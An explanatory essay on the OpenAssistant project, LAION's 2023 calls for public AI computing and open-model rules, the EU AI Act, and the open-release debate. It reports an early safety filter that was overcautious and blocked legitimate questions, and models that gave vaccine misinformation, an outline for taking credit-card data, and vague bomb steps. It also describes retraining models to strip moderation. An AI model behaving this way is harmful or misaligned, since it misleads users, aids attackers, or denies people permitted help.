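# OpenAssistant, LAION and the 2023 debate over open AI models

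## What was OpenAssistant, and what did its makers mean by democratizing alignment?

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that built open chat models and a public dataset of human-written conversations for training them. It began in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ended in October 2023, when its co-founder Yannic Kilcher announced the shutdown in a video (Willison, 2023). The German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) organized the work, and more than 13,500 people contributed to the first dataset. The founders said they wanted to "democratize" research on alignment, the task of making a model behave as people intend. LAION also asked governments to support open AI in 2023, so the project was part of a wider argument over who should hold the data and models behind chatbots.

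LAION was already known for its image datasets. Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) profiles Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg schoolteacher who ran LAION with a small team of volunteers. Hahn's *OpenAssistant*, a report for the German technology site heise, credits the datasets with making possible Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that appeared in August 2022. Two other co-founders, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, worked at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. According to Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), they wanted to change a situation in which companies such as Google and OpenAI kept their data and methods from the public.

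The chatbot project started modestly. On an early web page, LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT*, the participants introduced themselves as communities around two Discord servers, LAION's and Kilcher's. In February, Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues (2023) called for data in *We Need Your Help!*. Its four signatories were the co-founders: Kilcher, known for his YouTube videos on AI; the developer Andreas Köpf, who led the team; Huu Nguyen; and Schuhmann. Their ambitions had grown by then. In OpenAssistant's *Vision & Roadmap* slides, the team planned a usable assistant for January 2023, hoped to run it on consumer hardware, and wanted it to become the single platform through which all other systems would deal with humans.

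Their April release was later and narrower, consisting of a dataset, now known as OASST1, and a first set of models. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) described both in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. They thanked Redmond AI for computing power for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face for the machines that ran the finished models. By their account, LAION supplied legal input and an address for the website, a smaller role than the phrase "organized by LAION" in LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests.

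### How human judgements train a chat model

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering people. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. To address this, OpenAssistant adopted the three-step method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model.

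The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the base model further on those examples. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this.

In step two people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts here. Kilcher and colleagues followed the same mathematics. For a conversation x, a preferred answer y_w and a less preferred answer y_l, training makes this quantity as small as it can:

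loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a person who ranks four answers supplies six comparisons.

Step three is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name also used for the whole procedure. The SFT model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the SFT model towards higher scores. OpenAI had 31,000 prompts for this step, which needs no human labelling. The OpenAssistant team added a penalty for drifting too far from the original SFT model, because training for higher scores without limit eventually produces answers that score well only because of the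 reward model's mistakes.

These are small quantities of data by the standards of the field, and OpenAI needed only 40 contractors to produce the human part. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

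OpenAI published its training method but not the data needed to reproduce it. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) surveyed 15 would-be open alternatives in June 2023 and found that at best half shared the data from the human feedback step. They called the lack of this data a major bottleneck for smaller research teams.

### How the volunteers built the dataset

OpenAssistant responded to the shortage with a website where anyone could log in and do one small job at a time. Contributors' work was assembled into conversation trees. An opening prompt forms the root of a tree, each message can have several replies, and any path down from the root reads as one conversation between a "prompter" and an "assistant". An example on OpenAssistant's dataset page opens with the question of why we can't divide by zero. The question has two assistant replies, and under one of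 them a prompter moves on to irrational numbers.

Volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages in each conversation tree. The website asked for one message at a time, so the team lost little when someone quit partway through a conversation.

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. So many people liked this job that the team ran a lottery, which let only a fixed number of prompts go forward at any time.
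2. Other volunteers reviewed the prompt. If they judged it to be spam or otherwise unsuitable, the system abandoned the tree.
3. Volunteers wrote competing replies in the role of the assistant. This was the laborious part, since a good answer often needed research, and it earned extra points. Many contributors nevertheless told the team that they enjoyed it most.
4. Others continued as the prompter, with a follow-up question, a clarification or a change of direction. The team cared more about variety than polish here.
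5. Reviewers labelled the messages. They marked spam, hate speech, sexual content, personal information and text in the wrong language, and they could rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale.
6. Several people independently ranked the assistant replies to each prompt from best to worst.

The system closed a tree once it reached its target size. In the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, the target was nine messages and each ranking needed three people, but these settings changed during data collection.

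The organizers told volunteers in written guidelines to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when ranking replies, to disregard length and their own beliefs, and to place an honest admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. They also told contributors that the assistant should warn of the dangers and recommend a professional when asked about medicine, law or chemistry. They preferred warnings to refusing whole categories of request, but still wanted the assistant to discourage or turn down illegal and highly inappropriate requests. The rankings therefore reflect several volunteers' opinions of how well a reply met the organizers' rules.

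Points and leaderboards kept people working. Contributors received much of their points later, and only if others ranked their replies highly and didn't mark them as spam. A handful of human moderators used a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", to decide whom to look at first. It listed the users with the most reports, down-votes and negative labels. Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written, and they banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The team searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that some machine-written text must have gone undetected.

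By 12 April 2023 the volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks. The resulting dataset holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Models wrote 8,576 of the messages and people submitted the other 152,867. English and Spanish make up about 70% of the messages, and Slovak has 19 messages.

OASST1 contains 66,497 trees, but over 52,000 of them are just an opening prompt that nobody had answered, many presumably still waiting in the lottery. The team counted 10,968 trees as complete, with 92,365 messages. The cleaned file that OpenAssistant offers for training is a little smaller, at 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. For somebody who wants full conversations with ranked answers, OASST1 therefore has about ten thousand usable trees.

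The volunteers departed from the InstructGPT recipe in one respect, by writing nearly all of the answers in the finished dataset themselves. The project's README, in the copy that Ecosyste.ms keeps, describes a plan to sample several answers from a model and have people rank them. Even if every synthetic message was an assistant reply, volunteers submitted at least 61,038 of the 69,614 replies. This makes the dataset a richer source of examples for SFT but less suitable for the reward model, which is trained mostly on comparisons of people's answers and must later score a machine's.

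### Turning several rankings into one

People disagree about which reply is best, but the reward model has to be trained on a single ranking. The team combined people's rankings using ranked pairs, a voting method Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Kilcher and colleagues illustrated it with three voters and three replies. Two voters rank the replies A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, A, C.

The method first splits every ballot into pairs and counts them.

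| Pair | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3 | 0 |
| B over C | 3 | 0 |
| A over B | 2 | 1 |

It then goes through the pairs from the strongest win to the weakest and draws an arrow from each winner to the loser. The two unanimous pairs come first, giving arrows from A to C and from B to C. The arrow from A to B follows. Nothing points to A, so A ranks first in the merged order and is removed from the graph. Nothing then points to B, so B ranks second and C ranks last.

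Majorities don't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the three voters had chosen A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The majorities would then form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by two votes to one. Ranked pairs avoids this by skipping any arrow that would close a circle. All three majorities are equally strong here, so the winner depends on which pair the program happens to take last.

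The method may have made little difference for much of the data, because the settings in the paper allow at most two replies to a message, and with two replies ranked pairs is simply a majority vote. Merging the rankings also loses information, however many replies there are. The final order A > B > C does not show that one voter liked B best, so a reward model that learns from the merged order treats a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict alike.

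### Which models were open

The team released its code and data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Each model, however, inherited the terms of its base model.

The fully open OpenAssistant model had 12 billion parameters and was built on Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Stanley (2023), one of the developers, announced it on 15 April under Apache 2.0. The European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* entry still links to the text Pythia was trained on, the conversation data, the training code and both sets of weights, which is everything an outsider would need to retrace the work. Kilcher and colleagues called OpenAssistant the first fully open-source large-scale instruction-tuned model trained on human data. Stanley instead called the Pythia version the most capable fully open one, and named Dolly, from the company Databricks,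 as another fully open model.

The larger models, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, were based on LLaMA, which Meta had licensed for non-commercial research only. The team couldn't distribute weights that contained Meta's, so it published "XOR" files, which store the bitwise difference between Meta's weights and OpenAssistant's. Anyone who had the original LLaMA weights could combine them with these files to recover the finished model, but the files were useless to everyone else. In the discussion thread *What exactly does xor_codec.py do?* a user remarked that Meta could just support open research, and a member of the team agreed but replied that it didn't.

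The free chat website ran the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA version, so people who tried OpenAssistant there that April were using a model that was not fully open by the team's own standard. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the first models had only gone through instruction tuning. The team had released reward models but had not finished the RLHF training. Chat models with RLHF followed, along with versions built on Falcon, StableLM and Llama 2, each under its base model's licence.

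### What "democratizing" covered

Kilcher and colleagues argued that the few laboratories that could afford large-scale training and data collection had done most of the research on aligning language models. They wrote that this "monopolization of access to quality data" hindered inclusive and diverse research on some of the most important questions of the time. Publishing a dataset would let many more people take part.

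The charge of "monopolization" is overstated, because Anthropic, one of those laboratories, had already published human preference data, and so had OpenAI for the narrower task of summarizing Reddit posts. *RLTHF* (2025) gives the size of the training sets as 161,000 samples for Anthropic and 93,000 for OpenAI. Hahn found Anthropic's data among the sources for OpenAssistant's own RLHF work. The complaint is more accurate for conversations that people had written from scratch. Kilcher and colleagues noted that most of the open instruction data in early 2023 came from language models. A multilingual set with competing human answers and rankings was new. In April 2023, its makers hoped the release would make research more inclusive, but nobody had yet measured whether it did.

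"Democratize" also has several meanings, and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguished four in *Democratising AI*: democratizing use (more people can use a system), development (more people can help design and build it), profits (the money AI earns is spread more widely) and governance (the people AI affects have a say in decisions about it, including whether to release a model at all). They argued that the first three are about access, which can do harm as well as good, and that governance should take precedence because the public might reasonably choose to restrict access.

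The OpenAssistant paper aimed to democratize research, and thus the development of models, by giving researchers the data and code they needed. The README had the broader aim of democratizing use, to "give everyone access" to a great chat model. This conflicted with the paper, which advised people to use the models for academic research only. LAION also acknowledged that even the smallest models, at 7 billion parameters, were challenging to run on consumer machines, though compressed versions made it easier. As for profits, companies could build on the data for free, and the volunteers worked without pay.

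Governance is the hardest of the four to judge. Alignment data partly determines how an assistant behaves, and Seger and colleagues list the choice of values for AI among the questions that call for democratic discussion. On that view, the 13,500 people who wrote and ranked replies had some influence over a decision that 40 contractors and their employer had made for InstructGPT. Contributors could also propose changes to the guidelines on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. But the volunteers were self-selected, and most of those who answered the project's survey were men. Seger and colleagues think self-selected participants give a process only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, and would prefer a representative sample of the affected public.

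No one outside the project voted on whether to publish the models, either. Seger and colleagues raised this problem about Stability AI, whose chief executive defended open release as a way to keep AI out of the hands of an unelected central body but didn't address who should make that decision. The problem applies equally to OpenAssistant and to OpenAI, which didn't consult the public before keeping its own data closed.

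## What did LAION ask governments to do in 2023, and what came of it?

LAION asked governments for a public supercomputing centre that would train large AI models and publish them, and for European rules that left room for open-source development. Its petition for the centre gathered 3,627 signatures, and it made its case on regulation in two open letters to the European Parliament. The EU has since adopted an AI Act that treats open models more leniently than closed ones. It is also trying to build computing sites of the size LAION wanted, though these will belong to industry. There is no evidence that LAION's campaign led to either.

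### The petition

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later LAION answered with *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build an international research facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used to train AI models. The petition proposed modelling the facility on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly.

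Machine-learning and supercomputing researchers would operate the facility, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. The facility would publish GPT-4-class models as open source and let researchers examine the training data. Small companies and public bodies could adapt the models while keeping control of their own copies. The petition also asked for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where recognized experts would carry out high-risk work.

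This was a very large request for public research. According to Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, the Jülich machine on which LAION's researchers had trained image models, JUWELS, was one of Europe's biggest and had about 4,000 accelerators. The prominent supporters Hahn lists include the physicist Surya Ganguli and the AI researchers Irina Rish and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Hahn also lists people whose companies depended on open models, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and David Ha of Stability AI.

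Open Future, a European group that campaigns for digital public infrastructure, endorsed the idea. Its *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) described the proposal as democratizing AI in two ways, by having elected institutions oversee development and by making the technology available to everyone through open-source release. In Seger and colleagues' terms, LAION was asking for access and also for democratic governance, which OpenAssistant had mostly left out. Open Future also welcomed a proposal for governments to build something, when the European debate was mostly about restricting what companies built.

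The petition drew a modest public response, reaching 36% of LAION's goal of 10,000 signatures. More than half of those signatures came in the first month. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* counted more than 2,000 with over two months of the three-month campaign left. The hosting platform's record is contradictory about whether the petition was ever submitted. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists 1 June 2023 as the submission date, four weeks before the collection was due to end, but also gives the status as never submitted or handed over by the petitioner.

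### The argument and the objections to it

Schuhmann and colleagues began with the concentration of power, writing that universities, public agencies and whole countries were coming to depend on a few companies with little public accountability. Schuhmann told Hahn that providers could change a model's behaviour at any time without their customers' knowledge. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also omitted the model's size, architecture and training data, so independent safety researchers had little information to work with.

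However, a facility with 100,000 chips would also concentrate power, and companies might come to influence it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, raised the concern about corporate influence over proposals for a "CERN for AI" in general, because technology firms have far more expertise and money than public bodies. It also pointed to a possible remedy in CERN's constitution, which gives every member state one vote and two delegates, one for the government and one for national science. The petition called for democratic oversight but did not specify how the votes or seats would work.

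LAION also argued that a pause would backfire, because companies and states would continue their work in secret while public researchers would lose their chance to examine advanced systems. The petition on LAION's site calls the pause "understandable but untenable", whereas the version on openPetition calls it misguided and warns of malicious actors.

This argument is against a broader pause than the one proposed. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. Jenia Jitsev, one of the petition's authors, told Hahn that even the largest public supercomputers were too small to match industrial laboratories. Public researchers therefore had no training runs of that size to stop. LAION's argument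 about enforcement was stronger, since the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify a pause inside a secret laboratory.

Some opponents thought speed itself was the danger. One user who objected on openPetition cited a survey by the research group AI Impacts to argue that half of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. The petition's answer was that its safety laboratories would design "timely countermeasures". It did not discuss what should happen if they found a danger and had no countermeasure. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, whom Hahn quotes, thought fears of losing control to algorithms were pointless because programs, unlike the people who make them, have no intentions. But a system can do great damage without intending anything.

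In its petition, LAION argued for openness by predicting that more people would find faults in models if they could study the weights and data directly, which a company's online interface does not allow. The same access helps people who want to exploit those faults or remove a model's guardrails, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Finally, LAION assumed that public money could supply the necessary scale, but it named no price. The best available estimate is in *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They put the cost of a European facility with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, at €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for the units. Governments could afford that, though Juijn and colleagues considered it unrealistic to take the money from the existing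 EU budget and looked to joint borrowing or private partners.

It would be harder for a public laboratory to keep pace with private companies than to catch up with them. LAION's figure would have been enormous for a public laboratory in 2023, but a single start-up matched it a year later. Juijn and colleagues write that Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster of 100,000 chips by 2024, and that Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The eight European public supercomputers they counted had about 32,000 in total.

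A comment on openPetition signed by Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher in Oregon, supported building such a facility but complained that the petition oversold large language models, which were too untruthful for most uses. Other commenters asked what training data the facility would use. Some were artists who called LAION's existing datasets theft because LAION had compiled them from the web without asking. The petition promised to let researchers see the training data but did not specify where it would come from or whether its creators would have a say.

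### How far the comparison with CERN goes

CERN made sense because no single country could afford its accelerators. Large-scale AI training has a similar cost problem, but Chatham House doubted the rest of the comparison. CERN mostly does fundamental physics, while AI safety also concerns values and social effects, and some risks appear only when people use a particular application. Big scientific projects also tend to run late and over budget. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, although Chatham House conceded that a data centre is quicker to expand because its chips and servers are modular.

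Chatham House also worried that a public institute would depend on companies for access to the best models, and that its researchers would work too far from the laboratories where the risks arise. These concerns apply mainly to the safety research institute it had in mind. LAION's facility would have trained its own models, so it would have depended less on companies but needed much more money.

Geopolitics complicates both versions. Chatham House thought it harder to found an international body now than after the Second World War, with most leading laboratories in the United States and China. LAION invited a group of Western countries by name but not China, and leaving China out would have made agreement easier. But a facility that published its models would have made them available to China too, so member governments that saw AI as a contest would have been paying for their rival's research.

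### Publishing powerful models and confining dangerous ones

LAION's petition called for GPT-4-class models that anyone could use, and for high-risk work to take place in secure laboratories. Biology laboratories with security levels, by comparison, do not release their pathogens to the public. The two requests are compatible if experts first test each model in private and can refuse to release it, but the petition includes no such step. It also called for the results of safety research to be available to society at large, with no exception for results that would help an attacker.

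LAION's proposal came closest to setting a criterion when it said the safety laboratories would study developments that, by "broad scientific consensus", would predictably do significant harm. That standard was demanding because researchers in 2023 disagreed sharply about the dangers of large models, and the facility could have published a model while they were still arguing. Schuhmann and colleagues also wrote that technologies like GPT-4 were too powerful for a select few to control exclusively. On this reasoning, a model's power is a reason to share it, although it is equally a reason to restrict access.

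Juijn and colleagues did propose a rule, based on two tiers of security. Most research would be open and sit in the lower tier. The upper tier would be reserved for sensitive work and for any model whose capabilities pass set risk thresholds. If there is evidence that the next generation of models could, for example, help someone design a bioweapon, they would restrict open releases and have the institution build closed models itself. This removes the contradiction, but it gives up what LAION most wanted, which was open access to the most capable systems.

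### The letters to the European Parliament

LAION's second campaign was about the draft AI Act. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, dated 28 April 2023, was measured in tone and supported AI oversight in principle. LAION feared that the Act would treat every foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many tasks) as high-risk, and that companies could cope with this but volunteers and universities could not.

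The letter asked that open-source developers be able to comply with the Act, with exemptions "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed services such as ChatGPT, and that requirements be proportional to actual risk. It also asked the EU to build large public computing facilities, where researchers would test the highest-risk systems in a sandbox with strong security controls. Its supporters were a substantial part of European AI research, including the ELLIS network, the German AI Association (more than 400 member companies), and Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of an influential neural network design.

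Open Future shared the aim but not all of the reasoning. In its *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), Zuzanna Warso wrote that some risks of foundation models arise during research and development and cannot be fully addressed in the applications people later build. She wanted safeguards that made use of open projects' transparency, and rules without loopholes for malicious actors. In July LAION seemed to accept rules on models too, when it joined Open Future, GitHub, Hugging Face and others in proposals announced in Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). EleutherAI's list of the proposals includes proportional requirements for foundation models, with separate treatment for open-source development.

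The second letter, LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act* of 21 September, went further. It asked for an approach that "distinctly favors" open models, and for regulation that focused on applications rather than the underlying models. It suggested incentives for companies to publish their base models while keeping specialized versions proprietary. It no longer requested public computing or a secure sandbox. The whole ELLIS board signed, as did Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta had released Llama 2 for download in July and stood to gain from lighter rules.

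In this letter LAION called open models "inherently safer" and gave the Linux operating system as its example. But Linux differs in an important way, because its maintainers can correct a faulty line of code and users can install the update. A harmful ability in a trained model has no such line to correct, and anyone who wants that ability can keep the old model file.

### What the AI Act did with open models

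The Act the EU adopted in 2024 gives LAION part of what it asked for. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are. It has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which the letters called foundation models. Their developers must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on the model. Developers who publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence are exempt from both duties, but must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content.

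This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Juijn and colleagues put GPT-4's training at around 10^25 operations, so the model that LAION wanted a public laboratory to reproduce and publish is near the threshold for losing the exemption. The Act's approach is close to the proportionality of the April letter and very different from September's request to regulate mainly applications.

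The timing does not suggest that LAION was responsible. Warso reported that members of the Parliament had already reached their agreement when LAION published the April letter, and she expected that agreement to exempt open-source components but not foundation models. The later concession for open general-purpose models came after several larger organizations, including GitHub, had lobbied for something similar.

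### European plans since then

The phrase "CERN for AI" predates LAION's petition and has remained in use since. CLAIRE, a European research network whose co-founder Morten Irgens signed the April letter, had used it since 2018. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues took up that promise, and their account of how the idea became popular does not mention LAION.

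The EU's plan for AI gigafactories is the closest match in hardware to LAION's request. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, which would meet the petition's minimum. DW (2026) reports planned funding of €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future, only about €1 billion of EU money was firm when the call opened, and member states were expected to match it.

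The gigafactories differ from the facility LAION proposed in who controls them and what they are for. Industry will lead them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), and public money will buy computing time for researchers, companies and public bodies. The announcement does not require users to publish the models they train. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) drew attention to the tender's "market-driven model", which is far from the public mission Open Future had supported in 2023.

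None of the sites exists yet. Bids were originally due by 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, though bidders still had three weeks left. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then extended one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 so that member states could complete their budget procedures. On 30 November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension, to 30 December. The winners are due to be announced in early 2027 and should start operating within 18 months. If they take the full 18 months, they will start more than five years after the petition.

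RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, more closely matches LAION's concern for academic researchers but is much smaller. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes a single gateway to people, data, computing power and expertise that opened on 15 October 2026. According to Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the initial budget is €107 million, about a third of one percent of Juijn and colleagues' estimate for a full laboratory. RAISE also asks companies and foundations to donate models, computing time and software licences. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first donors. The petition on openPetition had called for science to be independent of Google, along with Microsoft and OpenAI.

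## Did open chat models invite misuse, or make AI easier to check?

OpenAssistant's models answered some requests that ChatGPT refused, including a few that they should have refused under the project's own rules. The team also published its prompts, replies and data, so outsiders could find such faults without asking permission. The evidence from 2023 therefore partly supports both sides. It is weaker evidence about later models, because the case against open release depends mostly on how capable a model is.

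### The New York Times tests

The New York Times tested OpenAssistant and other loosely moderated chatbots for *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), published that July. When OpenAssistant came out in April, the newspaper asked it about the apparent dangers of the Covid-19 vaccine. The reply began with the claim that vaccine makers "don't care if people die from their medications" and only want money. By July, its answers were closer to the medical consensus that the vaccines are safe and effective. The change helped people who used the project's website, but earlier models that people had already downloaded would still give the earlier kind of answer.

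OpenAssistant also suggested that a lump on the neck might need further biopsies, criticized Joe Biden's record as president and wrote the start of a seduction scene, which ChatGPT refused to do. Thompson gives no failure rate, so these replies show what the model could produce but not how often it did so. A question that presumes dangers also makes an answer about them more likely. A false claim about vaccines is more troubling than criticism of a president, which is ordinary political speech, because it could lead somebody to turn down a vaccine.

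The article also covered WizardLM-Uncensored, which the developer Eric Hartford had retrained to counteract an existing model's moderation. The model would not explain how to build a bomb but offered several ways of harming people. Hartford said users were responsible for what they did with it, as they are with a knife or a car.

### How much should the assistant refuse?

OpenAssistant's leaders wanted more control than Hartford did. Köpf told Thompson that the team had built a safety system, but in early tests it was too cautious and blocked some legitimate questions. The team was still refining it in July. The volunteers had split over whether the model should have limits at all. One person wrote in the project's chat room that the model should repeat a racial slur 1,000 times if a user asked, and chose this example because it was offensive.

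The written guidelines took a middle position by preferring warnings to refusals. Kilcher and colleagues based this on "informed consent", the idea that people may take a risk once they understand it. The assistant was also supposed to admit that a language model can be wrong, and to present at least two common viewpoints on matters of opinion. Contributors could not write anything that encouraged violence or broke German, British or American law, and they had to withhold information if a user seemed likely to use it for self-harm.

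Informed consent works well when the user is the one at risk, as with a question about medicine, but warning the user does nothing to protect anyone else the user might harm. To address this, the guidelines told the assistant to refuse illegal requests. They also told volunteers not to submit prompts that the assistant could only refuse, which kept unpleasant material out of the dataset but probably left the models with few examples of refusals.

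### The preference study

The first version of the OpenAssistant paper compared the project's own 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The team took 22 prompts from the project's lottery and generated one reply per prompt from each model. Volunteers saw the replies in random order, without the models' names, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They made about 7,000 comparisons across 348 submissions. OpenAssistant won 48.3% of those that were not ties, which suggested that it was almost as good as a leading commercial chatbot.

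Much of that result came from six prompts where GPT-3.5 refused or avoided the question. The appendix includes all the replies.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5's reply | OpenAssistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ritual for summoning spirits | Refused | 94.6% |
| Using "ethical hacking" to get people's credit card numbers | Refused | 84.4% |
| Rating the painkiller Novalgin from 1 to 10 | Gave no rating | 83.8% |
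| Introducing itself as a regular human | Described itself as a language model | 80.9% |
| Joe Biden against Joe Rogan in a street fight | Refused | 72.9% |
| How to build a bomb | Refused | 71.8% |

Without the spirits, hacking and bomb prompts, OpenAssistant has 2,078 wins in 4,976, or 41.8%. Its share falls to 40.1% if the street fight prompt is also excluded, which removes the remaining refusals, and to 34.2% if all six prompts are excluded.

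Some of the six wins were fair. A question about spirit rituals is harmless, and Hahn pointed out that these rituals are part of cultural and religious history. Hahn saw GPT-3.5's refusal as a reason to have assistants from several sources instead of one provider with its own preferences.

Voters also preferred three OpenAssistant replies that are harder to defend. The bomb reply advised against the attempt, then listed steps that were too vague to be useful. The hacking reply outlined a plan for taking personal data and ended with a reminder about authorization. The project's guidelines ruled out help with either request. The third reply rated Novalgin 8 out of 10 and called it low in toxicity, without the warning that the guidelines required for medical questions. The study is therefore better evidence of how much people dislike refusals than of which model was safer or more accurate.

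Where both models answered, OpenAssistant won narrowly on a couple of prompts and lost heavily on several others. It won only 7.6% of the votes on the ethics of time travel and 11.2% on a faulty Haskell program. GPT-3.5 identified that the program would never stop for even numbers, while OpenAssistant suggested changing the indentation and returned essentially the same code.

The team had also recruited voters through its own Discord server and social media, so many were probably supporters. Removing the models' names did not hide stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". The Pythia model had also trained on Alpaca, a dataset whose examples came from another language model, so the vote was not purely a test of the volunteers' work.

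Hahn put OpenAssistant's share at about 40% without the outliers and still considered that a strong result, which it was for a free model of that size. But Hahn thought it was probably an exaggeration to call OpenAssistant the first complete open-source chat model that could compete with GPT-3.5. Jeremy Howard, founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had made the same criticism on Twitter. The final version of the paper omits the claim from its abstract and main text, which report standard benchmarks instead. Readers could see why the original figure was so high only because the team had published every prompt and reply.

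### Is distribution the real problem?

Kilcher expected "some bad actors doing bad stuff" with OpenAssistant but thought the benefits were greater. In an interview with Thompson, he argued that the harm of fake news comes from its distribution. He said he could keep 10,000 false articles on his hard drive and nobody would care until a reputable publication ran one. He therefore thought it was up to platforms such as Twitter and Facebook to fix the problem.

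There is good support for the view that the reach of political disinformation depends more on who shares it than on whether AI made it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly unsettled the stock market in 2023. The picture was crude, and an old photograph would have worked as well. It spread because the account that posted it had Twitter's blue check mark, which made it look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with large followings shared it. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about the 2024 US election in the institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

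The political scientist Joshua Tucker drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In a comment quoted by Election Law Blog, he wrote that social media had already made misinformation easier to spread, AI had now made it easier to produce, and the danger lay in the combination. Who is right depends largely on the platforms, because AI-generated text adds little if moderators catch networks of fake accounts but makes each account more productive if they don't. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complained that YouTube, Instagram and others were cutting back their protections against misinformation. Kilcher's defence of open models thus relied on safeguards that other companies were weakening.

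The argument also leaves out harms that can occur without content spreading widely. OpenAssistant's vaccine answer could mislead the person who asked, even if that person never repeated it. Instructions for an attack can be dangerous even if only one person reads them. Kapoor and Narayanan name two more cases, sexual deepfakes and scams that use a cloned voice. A deepfake can cause great distress or be used for blackmail without spreading widely. In one voice scam, an employee transferred €220,000 because the caller sounded like his boss. OpenAssistant produced only text, but sexual deepfakes are a serious problem with the open image models that LAION's datasets helped to create.

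### Release without an undo button

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest statement of the critics' case that year. Its argument started from the premises that release is irreversible and that anyone with the weights and some expertise can train away a model's guardrails. A safety test before release is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave once other people can modify it.

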